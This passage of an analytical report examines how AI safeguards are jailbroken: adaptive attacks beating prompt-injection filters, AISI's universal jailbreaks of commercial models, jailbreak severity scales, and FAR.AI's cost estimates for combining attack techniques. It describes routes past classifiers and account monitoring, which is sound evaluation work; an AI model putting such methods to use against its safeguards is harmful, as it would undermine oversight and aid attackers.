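| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
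| Model Armor | Commercial filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini results are the clearest warning against relying on fixed tests. The model resisted the standard attack on every task even with no added defence, so a developer who relied on that test would have thought the model needed no protection. The adaptive attack, however, succeeded on three-quarters of the tasks.

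PIGuard did best with Gemini, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter in place, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such filters would keep even their modest protection if adjusted to give fewer false positives. Automated search can now beat classifiers that companies have deployed, as well as research prototypes.

People did better than the program. In a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, every challenge was beaten by at least one person. The competitors together succeeded on all 29 scenarios that both they and the program attempted, while the program succeeded on 69%. The best individual reached 75%, so the group's record was perfect largely because so many people took part. But a popular model also faces many attackers, and one who succeeds can share the method with the rest.

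### What the study leaves out

Supporters of layered safeguards can fairly object that these were mostly single defences, without the monitoring and account bans that a commercial developer would add. Nasr and colleagues tested whether someone could break each defence and deliberately did not study how hard it was. When they attacked the filters, their program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a criminal would normally see only whether the request had worked.

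Their competition offers some evidence of how much harder a defence can make an attack. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. At those rates, an attacker would need about nine attempts on average without a defence and 250 with MELON, which would give a monitoring team far more attempts to notice. A defence that someone can break may therefore still be useful as part of a larger system.

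MELON was unusual, though. For each of the four other defences in the competition, attackers' success rates on some models were higher with the defence than without it. This is probably because different people attempted different challenges, not because the defences helped attackers, but the results give little sign that these four made attacks much harder.

Access to a defence's design also explains only part of the attacks' success. With Llama 3.3 70B as the protected model, the automated attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full information. The human competitors were not told whether any defence was in place.

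Some tests layered defenses by pairing the specially trained MetaSecAlign with a filter. One filter, PIGuard, lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 96% to 64%, but the share of ordinary tasks the model completed also fell, from 73% to 38%. Nasr and colleagues also report that their attacks got past combinations of several filters. They still think filters are worth having, because filters stop some unskilled or opportunistic attackers. None of these combinations resembles a commercial system with staff who investigate accounts and repair weaknesses, but the results are a reason not to assume that more layers will be enough.

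The team left out one kind of defence because their attack would have failed against it in most of the scenarios. In this defence, the system plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so instructions hidden in that text can't change the plan. Good design can therefore defeat some attacks completely, although this approach suits only certain tasks. It seems unlikely to stop a jailbreak, because the harmful instruction comes from the user, whose request the system is supposed to carry out.

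The study is therefore stronger evidence against fixed tests than against commercial safeguards. Its criticism of fixed tests also applies to FAR.AI's leaderboard. Judging how well commercial systems hold up requires attacks on the systems themselves.

### AISI's record against commercial systems

The AI Security Institute works with leading developers to attack their models' safeguards, including those with several layers. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak, by its own strict definition, for every system it had tested. Basic techniques that anyone could find were enough to break some systems, while others took specialists many hours.

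Developers' record had not improved by the following spring. A 2026 New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express, described major gaps in every leading model the institute had tested, including Claude and Gemini. According to the report, the institute's red team had recently got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

The newspaper did not identify the model by number, but OpenAI's April 2026 account of GPT-5.5 almost certainly describes the same test. According to OpenAI, AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model takes a series of actions.

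OpenAI protected GPT-5.5 with much more than refusal training. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which reasons about the type of request and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI also investigates accounts that reach a set level of cyber risk and can restrict or ban them. Customers must pass additional checks to use the most sensitive cyber capabilities. The jailbreak got harmful answers despite both the model's training and the monitors, so the objection that academic defences were single layers does not apply here.

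OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards after the test. AISI tried to check them, but a configuration problem in the version it received prevented it from verifying the final system, so we have no independent test of whether the changes fixed the weakness found in the test.

OpenAI has some other evidence that the final version was stronger: it blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that separate teams of outside red-teamers had found and verified. But OpenAI already knew about those attacks when it settled on the final version, so this was a fixed test of the kind that Nasr and colleagues criticise. It does not show how long a skilled team starting again would have needed to get through.

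For its next models, OpenAI argued that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers throughout the chain. This argument is convincing if an attacker gets only one forbidden reply, but less convincing if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because the same technique may work at each step. The layers that would still help are those that depend on something other than the content of a single exchange, such as identity checks or a record of suspicious behaviour.

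### Access, monitoring and the next repair

AISI's testers have advantages that most criminals lack. They are specialists who do this work full time, and they can keep attacking without worrying about arrest. Before the release of GPT-5.5, OpenAI also gave them a near-final version and another that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. But developers do not tell the institute's researchers how they trained their leading models, according to The Indian Express.

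Permission to attack a model may matter more than technical access to it. Reporters saw AISI's team use software to send thousands of questions to one unnamed chatbot before its safeguards failed. An ordinary customer could have been banned for doing this. AISI's six hours, like Anthropic's red-team hours, presumably don't include any time lost to bans.

The reply gives good reason to think that a real attack would be slower and riskier than a test, and that some attackers would give up, but it does not show that monitoring would have stopped a skilled group. The system that flags accounts relies partly on classifiers, so a jailbreak that makes a harmful exchange look harmless may also keep the account below the level that triggers a review. Attackers are most likely to be caught while they are still searching for a jailbreak, and much less likely once they have found one.

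Developers can also respond to attacks. The title of Nasr and colleagues' paper describes a test in which the defence stays the same while the attacker adapts, but a company that runs its own model can change it the next day. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the newspaper that companies try to fix the problems his team reports and strengthen their systems with its help. The attacker then keeps the advantage of moving second only until the developer learns of the attack and fixes the weakness.

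A repair achieves more if it covers a whole class of attacks rather than only the one that someone reported. Anthropic's experience with role play in 2023 was discouraging, since closing one route left many others open. AISI's tests of biological safeguards are more encouraging. The time experts needed to get through rose from minutes to hours, which suggests that repeated work can remove the easy routes, although the experts still succeeded. Supporters of this view can accept that jailbreaks are getting harder to find and still expect that someone will keep finding them.

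We would learn more about the value of monitoring from a test under realistic conditions. Skilled attackers would use ordinary accounts, with every layer of safeguards switched on, and the staff who review suspicious accounts would not know about the test. The developer could ban the testers and fix weaknesses as it found them. If the testers still developed a universal jailbreak and kept using it for weeks, the argument that monitoring and bans provide protection would be much weaker. If they kept losing their accounts before they found one, we could infer much less from AISI's unbroken record about what criminals can do.

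## The view that what a break adds is what matters

An attacker who gets past a model's safeguards still has to get something useful from the model. Several developers and security specialists therefore judge a jailbreak mainly by how much it adds to what the attacker could already do with search engines, existing tools and other models. If it adds nothing, the safeguard has failed but the attacker is no more dangerous than before.

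Tom's Hardware gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Black-market services already sell these attacks, and models with fewer safeguards will help with them, so a jailbreak that gets the same help from a leading model adds little. The jailbreak would matter more if it produced a better attack than the attacker could have bought.

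On this view, counting jailbreaks can mislead. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest of four models and none against the two strongest. Those counts indicate which safeguards break more easily, but a hundred jailbreaks that produce textbook material could do less harm than one that helps a professional hacker find unknown flaws in banking software. Similarly, Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said in comments published by WIRED that test results for Gemini were not a comprehensive assessment of the model's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity.

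The record of expert attacks also supports this view. If skilled testers can eventually break every safeguard, one more break is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security professionals, compares jailbreaks to flaws in ordinary software. Security teams accepted long ago that programs will always have flaws, so they rate each one and decide which to repair first. The article also cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

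If developers treated every break as serious, they would also have to block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic uses capability gain to decide what Claude Fable 5 should block. It tries to stop the model from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a vulnerability, Anthropic would prefer to let Fable 5 find it too, since defenders can then fix it and attackers have other ways to learn of it. In practice, the safety margin still blocks many requests to find such vulnerabilities. The intended boundary moves as other models improve, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

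### Four scores and a stopping rule

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A reviewer gives each jailbreak four scores and adds them up.

The reviewer starts with capability gain, comparing the jailbreak with the scanners, public attack software and other resources that attackers already have. The highest score, 4, is for output that matches a human expert's or greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower because, when only a few of a jailbreak's many suggestions work, the attacker needs the expertise that the model was supposed to provide to pick them out.

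If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0 ("Informational"), no matter how many tasks it works on or how many people know about it.

Otherwise, the reviewer next scores breadth, the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero here. The remaining scores measure how quickly the jailbreak could become a real problem. "Ease of weaponization" is the effort needed to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack, and "discoverability" is how easily an attacker could obtain it. A public jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

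Anthropic separates skill in hacking from skill in manipulating language models. Capability gain depends on how much the output helps someone who knows about cyberattacks, while ease of weaponization depends on how much someone needs to know about prompting. A jailbreak could therefore be valuable to expert hackers but very hard for them to use.

The total determines a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, where 1 is low, 2 medium, 3 high and 4 critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switched off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would be CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack that common tutorials already explain would be CJS-0.

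A reviewer may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced one especially dangerous result, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something the developer can't fix soon, or it may be much worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

These exceptions partly make up for a weakness of adding the scores. A jailbreak with a very large gain that almost nobody could find or use may get the same total as one with a small gain that anybody could use. The developer would need to respond differently to each, but the total alone would not show this.

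### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, and assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then. The capability gain would have been large, because an attacker would have learned how to break into a great many systems before their owners could fix the flaw.

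Anthropic then imagines a jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find the same flaw, Log4Shell. Every scanner can now detect it and its details are public, so the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have changed.

The Log4Shell example shows that a jailbreak's output can have little value, since nobody needs a jailbreak to learn about that flaw today. It is less convincing as a test of what the jailbreak can do. A model that found the flaw in 2021 would have discovered something unknown, while a present-day model may remember it from its training data. If the present-day model can also discover unknown flaws of the same kind, the jailbreak that unlocks this ability could be very dangerous, even though the demonstration was harmless. To score the jailbreak and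 not just its output, a reviewer therefore has to try it on flaws that are not yet public.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Jailbreak Rating Framework, a November 2026 draft from the Frontier Model Forum, is similar and also covers only cyber jailbreaks. Kumari reports that the Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, calls the draft version 1.0 and is accepting comments until 21 December.

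The Forum's reviewers score each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two scores make up the jailbreak's severity, and the last two make up its likelihood. Their sum gives a final rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain is the most important score and acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the others.

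The baseline changes here too. A capability gain of 0 means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing models and tools. The Forum stresses that such a jailbreak may still be harmful, but expects developers to deal with it through their usage policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings. A gain of 3 means the jailbroken model is about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards.

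The Forum seems to compare the jailbreak with other tools at the bottom of that range (0) and with the same model's unprotected ability at the top (3). A jailbreak of a mediocre model could fit both descriptions, because it might remove every restriction and still add nothing to what attackers already have. The Forum presumably wants the comparison with other tools to decide such cases, but it would help if the final version made this explicit.

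A hypothetical case shows how the two systems work. Suppose a tester with privileged access spends months developing a jailbreak that gets a model to find software flaws that normally only the best human experts can find. The jailbreak works on many programs but not for other kinds of cyberattack, and a skilled person has to steer the model throughout. The tester reports it privately. Later, someone posts the method online, and then a free model appears that can do the same work without a jailbreak.

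| Score | Private report | Method posted online | Free model can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: capability gain | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Anthropic: breadth | Middle | Middle | Not scored |
| Anthropic: ease of weaponization | Low | Low | Not scored |
| Anthropic: discoverability | 0 | Full score | Not scored |
| Forum: capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Forum: capability scope | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
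| Forum: ease of deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forum: ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The jailbreak's scope score on the Forum's scale stays below 3, the top score, because a 3 requires a jailbreak to work in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. When the tester first reports the jailbreak, its severity is high and its likelihood is zero, so the developer probably has time for a careful repair. Once the method is online, the severity is the same but the likelihood is higher, and the repair is urgent. The Forum rates severity and likelihood separately, which makes this change easier to see than a single total would.

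In the last column, Anthropic's level falls to CJS-0, and the Forum's low capability gain limits its final rating. The developer has not repaired anything, but another company has released a model.

### What jailbroken answers are worth

To score capability gain, a reviewer needs to know whether the answers are correct and whether an attacker could use them. Accuracy varies a great deal between jailbreaks. The disguises that Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 4 made its answers much less accurate, but the universal jailbreaks that the AI Security Institute found reduced accuracy only slightly.

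The AI Security Institute also tested how much a model could help people without a scientific background write protocols, which are step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering viruses. One group could use frontier models and another only the internet. The group with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute does not name the models.

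The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, about 34% of the group with models would have, and if 40% had, about 76% would have, which is a large improvement in either case.

The institute scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. It also checked some protocols in a laboratory to validate the scores. However, the comparison covers only written protocols, and a beginner may still fail to carry out good instructions.

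A randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 came closer to that question by testing novices' performance in the laboratory itself. It found no significant effect on its main outcome. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the more capable models released since. It also doesn't show that the models it used made no difference, because a trial can miss a modest effect.

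These two results are compatible, because models may help beginners much more with writing a plan than with the physical work, where skill with equipment and the ability to notice mistakes matter. The AI Security Institute found a similar unevenness in computer-based work. Models with tools could find the genetic sequences needed to design plasmids (small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering) but struggled to complete a design from start to finish.

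Supporters of the capability-gain test can cite this as evidence that a harmful-looking answer is a poor measure of danger. But the trial's result justifies less alarm only about beginners in laboratories. An experienced biologist already has the practical skills and might gain more from a plan. In cybersecurity, a model that can run software may carry out much of the attack itself, often leaving no physical work for the attacker to get wrong.

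Both studies also measured something slightly different from the capability gain of a jailbreak. The institute compared frontier models with the internet alone, whereas Anthropic and the Forum also include other AI models in the baseline. If a freely available model could have helped the participants just as much, jailbreaking a frontier model would have added nothing by Anthropic's or the Forum's measure, even though AI had made a large difference.

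### A baseline that keeps rising

That last case leads to the most serious objection. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and all three block the same dangerous task. Someone breaks the first company's safeguards, and the company does not repair them. Jailbreaking the second or third model now adds nothing, because attackers can already use the first. Once all three have been broken, each company can truthfully say that its own failure made no difference, because attackers could use another company's model. Yet attackers have a capability they would have lacked if all three companies had kept their safeguards working.

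A developer can raise the baseline with its own products. Anthropic argued that the June 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5 had unlocked nothing unusual because weaker models could do the same tasks. According to Resilient Cyber, those models included two of Anthropic's own, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison was still relevant to how dangerous the jailbreak was. But if a developer's older models always count toward the baseline, each release can make the next failure look less serious.

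Defenders of the test reply that the baseline reflects what attackers can already get. They argue that refusing to help with something freely available elsewhere protects nobody and inconveniences people with legitimate reasons to ask. This is a good argument for deciding how urgently a developer should respond to a particular jailbreak, but a weak one for judging whether the developer's safeguards work, because they failed in the same way whether or not a rival's had failed first.

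A developer can also act on a low-severity finding. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the June technique, although it considered the finding minor. If reviewers also recorded which tools set the baseline, others could see whether a score of zero depended on a downloadable model, which nobody can withdraw, or on another company's broken safeguard, which that company could repair.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the "baselining challenge" an open question and suggested that common practices across companies might help. The new framework gives companies a common scoring system, but two reviewers who choose different baselines could still give the same jailbreak very different scores.

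### Small gains and narrow breaks

Another objection is that small gains can add up. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and an attacker has an 80% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is about 11%. A jailbreak that raises each chance to 90% looks only slightly useful at any one step, but it raises the chance of completing the whole attack to about 35%. Anthropic used the same kind of reasoning to argue that a partly effective safeguard can stop most weapons projects, and that reasoning applies equally to help that gets past the safeguard.

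The scales can partly account for this. A jailbreak that helps with many different steps should score high on breadth or scope, and Anthropic lets reviewers raise the level when several weaknesses are worse together. However, the reviewer has to consider the whole attack. A reviewer who compares the jailbreak with existing tools one step at a time may find a negligible gain at each step, and would then stop scoring before considering breadth.

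Small gains may also matter because many people receive them. On Anthropic's scale, help that is useful only to novices scores lower for capability gain than help that speeds up experts. That makes some sense for cyberattacks, where experts can do damage that novices can't. It would work badly for biological weapons, because Anthropic's biological safeguards are aimed largely at people with only basic technical training. A biological version of the scale would have to give more weight to help for novices.

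AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that jailbreaks that work on only a few tasks can still be dangerous if they target high-risk areas. An attacker who needs to get into one important system may need only one flaw. Anthropic's scale would give such a jailbreak zero for breadth, so its final level would depend heavily on whether the reviewer used the exception for a single very dangerous result.

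### Who decides the score

Resilient Cyber objects that companies would own and maintain the scale used to grade their own failures. A company that finds a serious jailbreak may face bad publicity, lost sales or government restrictions, so it has reasons to prefer a low score. The rule against lowering the final level doesn't help if a company wrongly scores capability gain as zero, because the scoring ends there.

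The article suggests giving the work to an established security organisation, preferably OWASP, which is known for its lists of common software weaknesses and is already developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. This would be more independent, though not completely. The project's founding members include the article's author and people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the US National Security Agency (NSA).

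*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the government do the assessments. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. They would then judge how many kinds of request it worked on, whether it also worked in long automated tasks, how dangerous the results were and how many people could obtain the jailbreak.

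This would answer much of the complaint about self-grading, because an outside body would run the comparison with other models. CNAS also treats the danger of the unlocked content as one of four considerations and doesn't end the assessment when that danger is low. But a government may have reasons to exaggerate a jailbreak or play it down, so it would need to publish enough of its reasoning for others to notice. If the assessors gave each company the other models' results in confidence, they could also ask all the companies to fix the same weakness, which a company can't arrange by scoring its own jailbreaks.

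### Severity scores and actual attacks

Both scales borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber warns that many organisations came to rely on CVSS too heavily, citing research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines and adopted another method. CVSS does not account for whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected system.

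According to the article, the same jailbreak technique is much more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against one that answers customers' questions. Kumari writes that Microsoft likewise recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access. This distinction matters a great deal to a business that connects a model to its own systems, but less when a criminal opens an account and supplies the tools, because the criminal then decides what the model can reach.

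The lack of information about real use is a bigger problem for AI misuse than for ordinary software flaws. Security teams can consult the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a software flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that using it could reduce risk as much as using CVSS, with an eighth of the repair work. The jailbreak scales estimate how easy a technique would be to find and use, but a reviewer can't yet check those estimates against a comparable public record of attacks.

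Anthropic has some of the material for such a record. It studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and catalogued 13,873 actions that used 482 techniques. The account holders may not have needed jailbreaks for all of these actions. To learn how much the model added, investigators would have to work out which actions the same people could have managed with their existing tools.

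## What expert hours, success rates and dollar costs can show

The three views draw on many of the same tests but disagree, partly because the tests measure different things. Expert hours measure how long skilled people took to find a jailbreak, success rates measure how often attempts work, and dollar costs estimate what an attacker would pay to use the model while looking for a jailbreak. The same safeguards can look strong on one measure and weak on another. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without finding a universal jailbreak, while the AI Security Institute (AISI) found several, often within hours, and both results can be right.

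### One break is one draw

Luck affects how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, because the idea that works may be the third one they try or the thirtieth.

To see how much luck could matter, suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, however long the search has lasted. A single result of 7 hours would then be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from about 2 hours to about 280. AISI compared its 7-hour break with a 10-minute one on an earlier model, and the UK government's 40-fold figure is the ratio of those two single results. If the two models were equally strong, the later one would take at least that much longer to break about one time in 43, so it was probably harder to break. But the true ratio of their average break times could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1,600, at the same confidence.

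Real searches may vary less than this, because experts usually start with the techniques most likely to work. The 10 minutes also don't include the time someone else spent finding the published weakness.

Estimates of how long it takes to break a safeguard should also count the hours of people who failed. In Anthropic's test of its newest classifiers, the one high-risk break took the person who found it 30 hours, but the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. Someone starting out, who can't know whether they will succeed, should expect something closer to the larger number, although one success is too few for a good estimate.

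The rule for ending a test also affects the result. If testers stop at the first break, they have only one measured time and can't tell how much it would vary. If they give up after 40 hours, they know only that a break takes longer than that, and leaving such cases out of an average makes the safeguard look weaker than it is. The AI Security Institute has released optstop, a tool for model evaluations that keeps a test running while the result is uncertain and stops it once the estimate is precise or stable. Using a similar rule in red-teaming would mean paying experts to keep searching after they had succeeded, which few developers have much reason to do.

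Testers also improve with practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than a month of attacks by four private red-teaming organisations. OpenAI chose groups it had worked with before, and many of their testers had developed techniques on earlier models. The hours they spent on GPT-5.6 don't include that earlier work. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks in AISI's field become more sophisticated as defences improve. An attack that takes seven hours in 2026 may therefore reflect a stronger safeguard than one that took seven hours in 2024.

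Automation makes expert hours even harder to interpret. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically, equivalent to running an eight-GPU server for ten years. A count of expert hours would include only the time OpenAI's staff spent setting up and supervising the search.

The access testers have probably affects their results the most. OpenAI let its outside testers read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI also gave AISI versions of its models with some protections removed, and switched off individual safeguards so that testers could attack the others separately. If a system had three layers of safeguards, and each could be beaten by only one of twenty tricks, a tester who could see which layer blocked an attempt would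 need at most 60 tries, while an outsider who learned only that the attempt had failed might need up to 8,000.

This may explain much of the gap between AISI's hours and an estimate in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. According to the episode's summary, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

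### Many attempts at a low rate

A success rate averages over many attempts, so luck affects it less. But a low rate may offer little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 attempts, that chance rises to 95%.

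The formula doesn't work when the result of one attempt helps predict the next. Suppose one safeguard misses a random 1% of attempts, while another always misses the same 1% of requests and blocks the rest. Attacks succeed 1% of the time against both. But an attacker who sends a single request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through the first safeguard at least once, and only a 1% chance of getting through the second. The formula also fails when attackers learn from refusals or lose accounts.

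FAR.AI's results contain a small example of this ambiguity. Timm and colleagues sent each model 360 harmful requests ten times without any jailbreak, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the ten replies was harmful. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. The success rate per attempt against Grok could be anywhere from about 0.4%, if only one of the ten replies to each of those 15 requests was harmful, to about 4%, if all ten were.

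Success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a benchmark of practical cybersecurity tasks in which the attacker has to get past the safeguards over hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10%. If a task takes 200 steps and each has the same independent chance of getting through, a 10% success rate means that chance is about 99%. A 10% success rate on long tasks can therefore reflect a much weaker safeguard than the same rate on single questions.

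OpenAI then strengthened the system and the rate fell to zero. That zero applies to one attack that the company already knew about.

Some rates cover only part of a system. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. These figures probably exclude the classifiers, because OpenAI presents them as evidence of better training in the model itself. FAR.AI attacked the complete service, which may explain why it found no universal jailbreak even though Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's tests. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would need two for a better-than-even chance of getting past Sol's refusals and eight for Astra's.

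Scores can also change from one edition of a test to the next. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25 in its July index and 70.28 in August. A change in the model, its safeguards or the test could have caused this jump, and each would mean something different for an attacker.

### When the grader is wrong

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so testers use another model to decide which ones are harmful. Crude grading exaggerates how often attacks succeed. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that some researchers count a jailbreak as successful if the reply starts by agreeing to help. That method would count some safe replies as successful jailbreaks, because OpenAI now trains its models to answer only the safe part of a dangerous request, and a model asked about explosives may agree to help and then recommend a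 licensed professional.

FAR.AI's graders are stricter, and Timm and colleagues checked them against 600 answers that five red-teamers had labelled by hand. The graders agreed with the final human labels 89% of the time. They wrongly accepted 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. Reviewers rechecked the 84 answers on which people and graders had disagreed, and changed the human label on 18. They did not recheck the answers on which both had agreed, so the review could only improve the graders' measured accuracy.

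The two kinds of grading error matter for different models. If a well-defended model gives one harmful answer in 1,000 requests, a grader that wrongly counts 2.3% of the other responses as successes will report about 23 false successes and at most one real one. FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak mostly avoids this problem because it requires an attack to work on three-quarters of the requests in a risk area, and scattered false successes can't add up to that many.

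For weakly defended models, the successes that graders miss matter more. At the graders' average error rates, an attack that worked on 75% of requests would score about 58% and fail to qualify as universal. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are therefore probably too low, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge.

The problem is worst in biology, where the graders missed 20 of 60 true jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score only 67% on average. The misses must lower some attacks' scores by less than that, because the same test found ten universal biology jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cybersecurity, where the graders missed only 11% of true jailbreaks.

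We don't know how many successful jailbreaks the graders miss on the best-defended models. The hand-labelled answers included 200 from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none of these was a real jailbreak according to the final labels, so they can't be used to measure the miss rate. The check did not include Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The graders also use checklists that Timm and colleagues built from the replies of a jailbroken DeepSeek model, so an equally dangerous answer that took a different approach might score badly. The graders don't measure accuracy either, and the evidence on how much jailbreaks reduce it is mixed. Gleave cited research at ETH Zurich in which accuracy fell by up to 92% when researchers jailbroke models trained to refuse mathematics questions. He also cited work at Anthropic that found almost no loss in newer models. He thinks nobody should rely on lost accuracy for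 safety.

### How FAR.AI arrived at $58

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Its library has 67 techniques: 23 ways of framing a request, 21 additions that put pressure on the model or change the context, 17 ways of disguising the text or turning it into other media, and 6 scripted follow-up messages. FAR.AI took most of them from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and adapted them because developers often block exact copies of well-known attacks. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

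FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random from this pool, and its red-teamer chose another 500. Each of the five risk areas had 72 requests. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed and that did not mention a harmful purpose, and the other half made the harmful purpose clear.

Running every combination on every request would have taken more than two million attempts for four models, so FAR.AI screened the combinations first. A combination had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a risk area, then on at least 12 of 24 others, before the researchers ran it on all 72. An attack that would score 75% on the full set has about a 3% chance of failing the first screen, so screening probably lost few universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also ran the first screen on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning, which should have made them slightly easier to break than at the high setting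 planned for later stages.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Reported cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok in 1,000 draws, so an attacker combining techniques at random would need about 16 draws on average to find one. At $58 per jailbreak found, each draw cost about $3.65 and the whole search about $3,650. For Gemini, the search found 18, or one in about 56 draws, at roughly $5 a draw. Because 18 is a small count, the true average for Gemini could be anywhere from about 35 to 88 draws.

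The expert needed far fewer attempts, about 1.3 per find for Grok and 2.2 for Gemini. But the models and risk areas that did worst against random combinations also did worst against the expert's, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently without finding new kinds.

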